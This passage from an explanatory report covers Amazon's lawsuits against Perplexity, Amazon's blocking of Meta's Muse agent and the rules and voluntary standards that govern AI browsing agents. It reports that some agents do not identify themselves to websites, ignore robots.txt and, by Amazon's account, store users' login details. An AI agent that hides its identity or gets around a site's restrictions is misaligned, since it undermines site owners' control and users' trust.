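Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law, which doesn't require Amazon to prove hacking. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that its own servers contradicted.

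At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The reasoning that protected the company in August would not apply to those devices if Perplexity's servers turn out to contact Amazon directly when people use them.

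On 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted as Amazon customers. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. The block shows that a website can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, but not how many go undetected.

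### Binding rules and voluntary standards

Few of the rules that bear on these agents require a developer to publish safety tests or identify an agent to websites.

| Rule or standard | Who has to follow it | What it means for these agents |
|---|---|---|
| The Ninth Circuit's August ruling | Federal courts in California and eight other western states | The user, not the developer, accesses the site when an agent works as Comet did |
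| A website's terms of use | Users who have accepted them | The site can prohibit agents and act against users who bring one |
| The EU's AI Act | Developers that offer AI systems in the EU | People who deal directly with an AI system must be told so, unless it is obvious |
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to avoid certain pages | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Agents acting for a user often ignore it |
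| The IETF's standard for signed requests, and its draft for bots | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Developers can choose to sign, and sites can choose to check |
| Guidance from NIST, the US standards body, which took up agent security and identity in 2026 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Developers can use it when they design and test agents |

The EU's duty concerns people who deal with an AI system, so it would apply more naturally to an agent that chats with a shop assistant than to one that only loads the shop's pages. The IETF's proposed standard covers agents that load pages, but it was still a draft in September 2026. Even if finished, it would explain how to sign a request but not require anyone to sign.

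*The 2025 AI Agent Index* concludes that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that governments may need to require specific disclosures. A law that required only a system card could still leave gaps. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, for example, is among the most thorough in the Index but gives no prompt injection results for the complete product.
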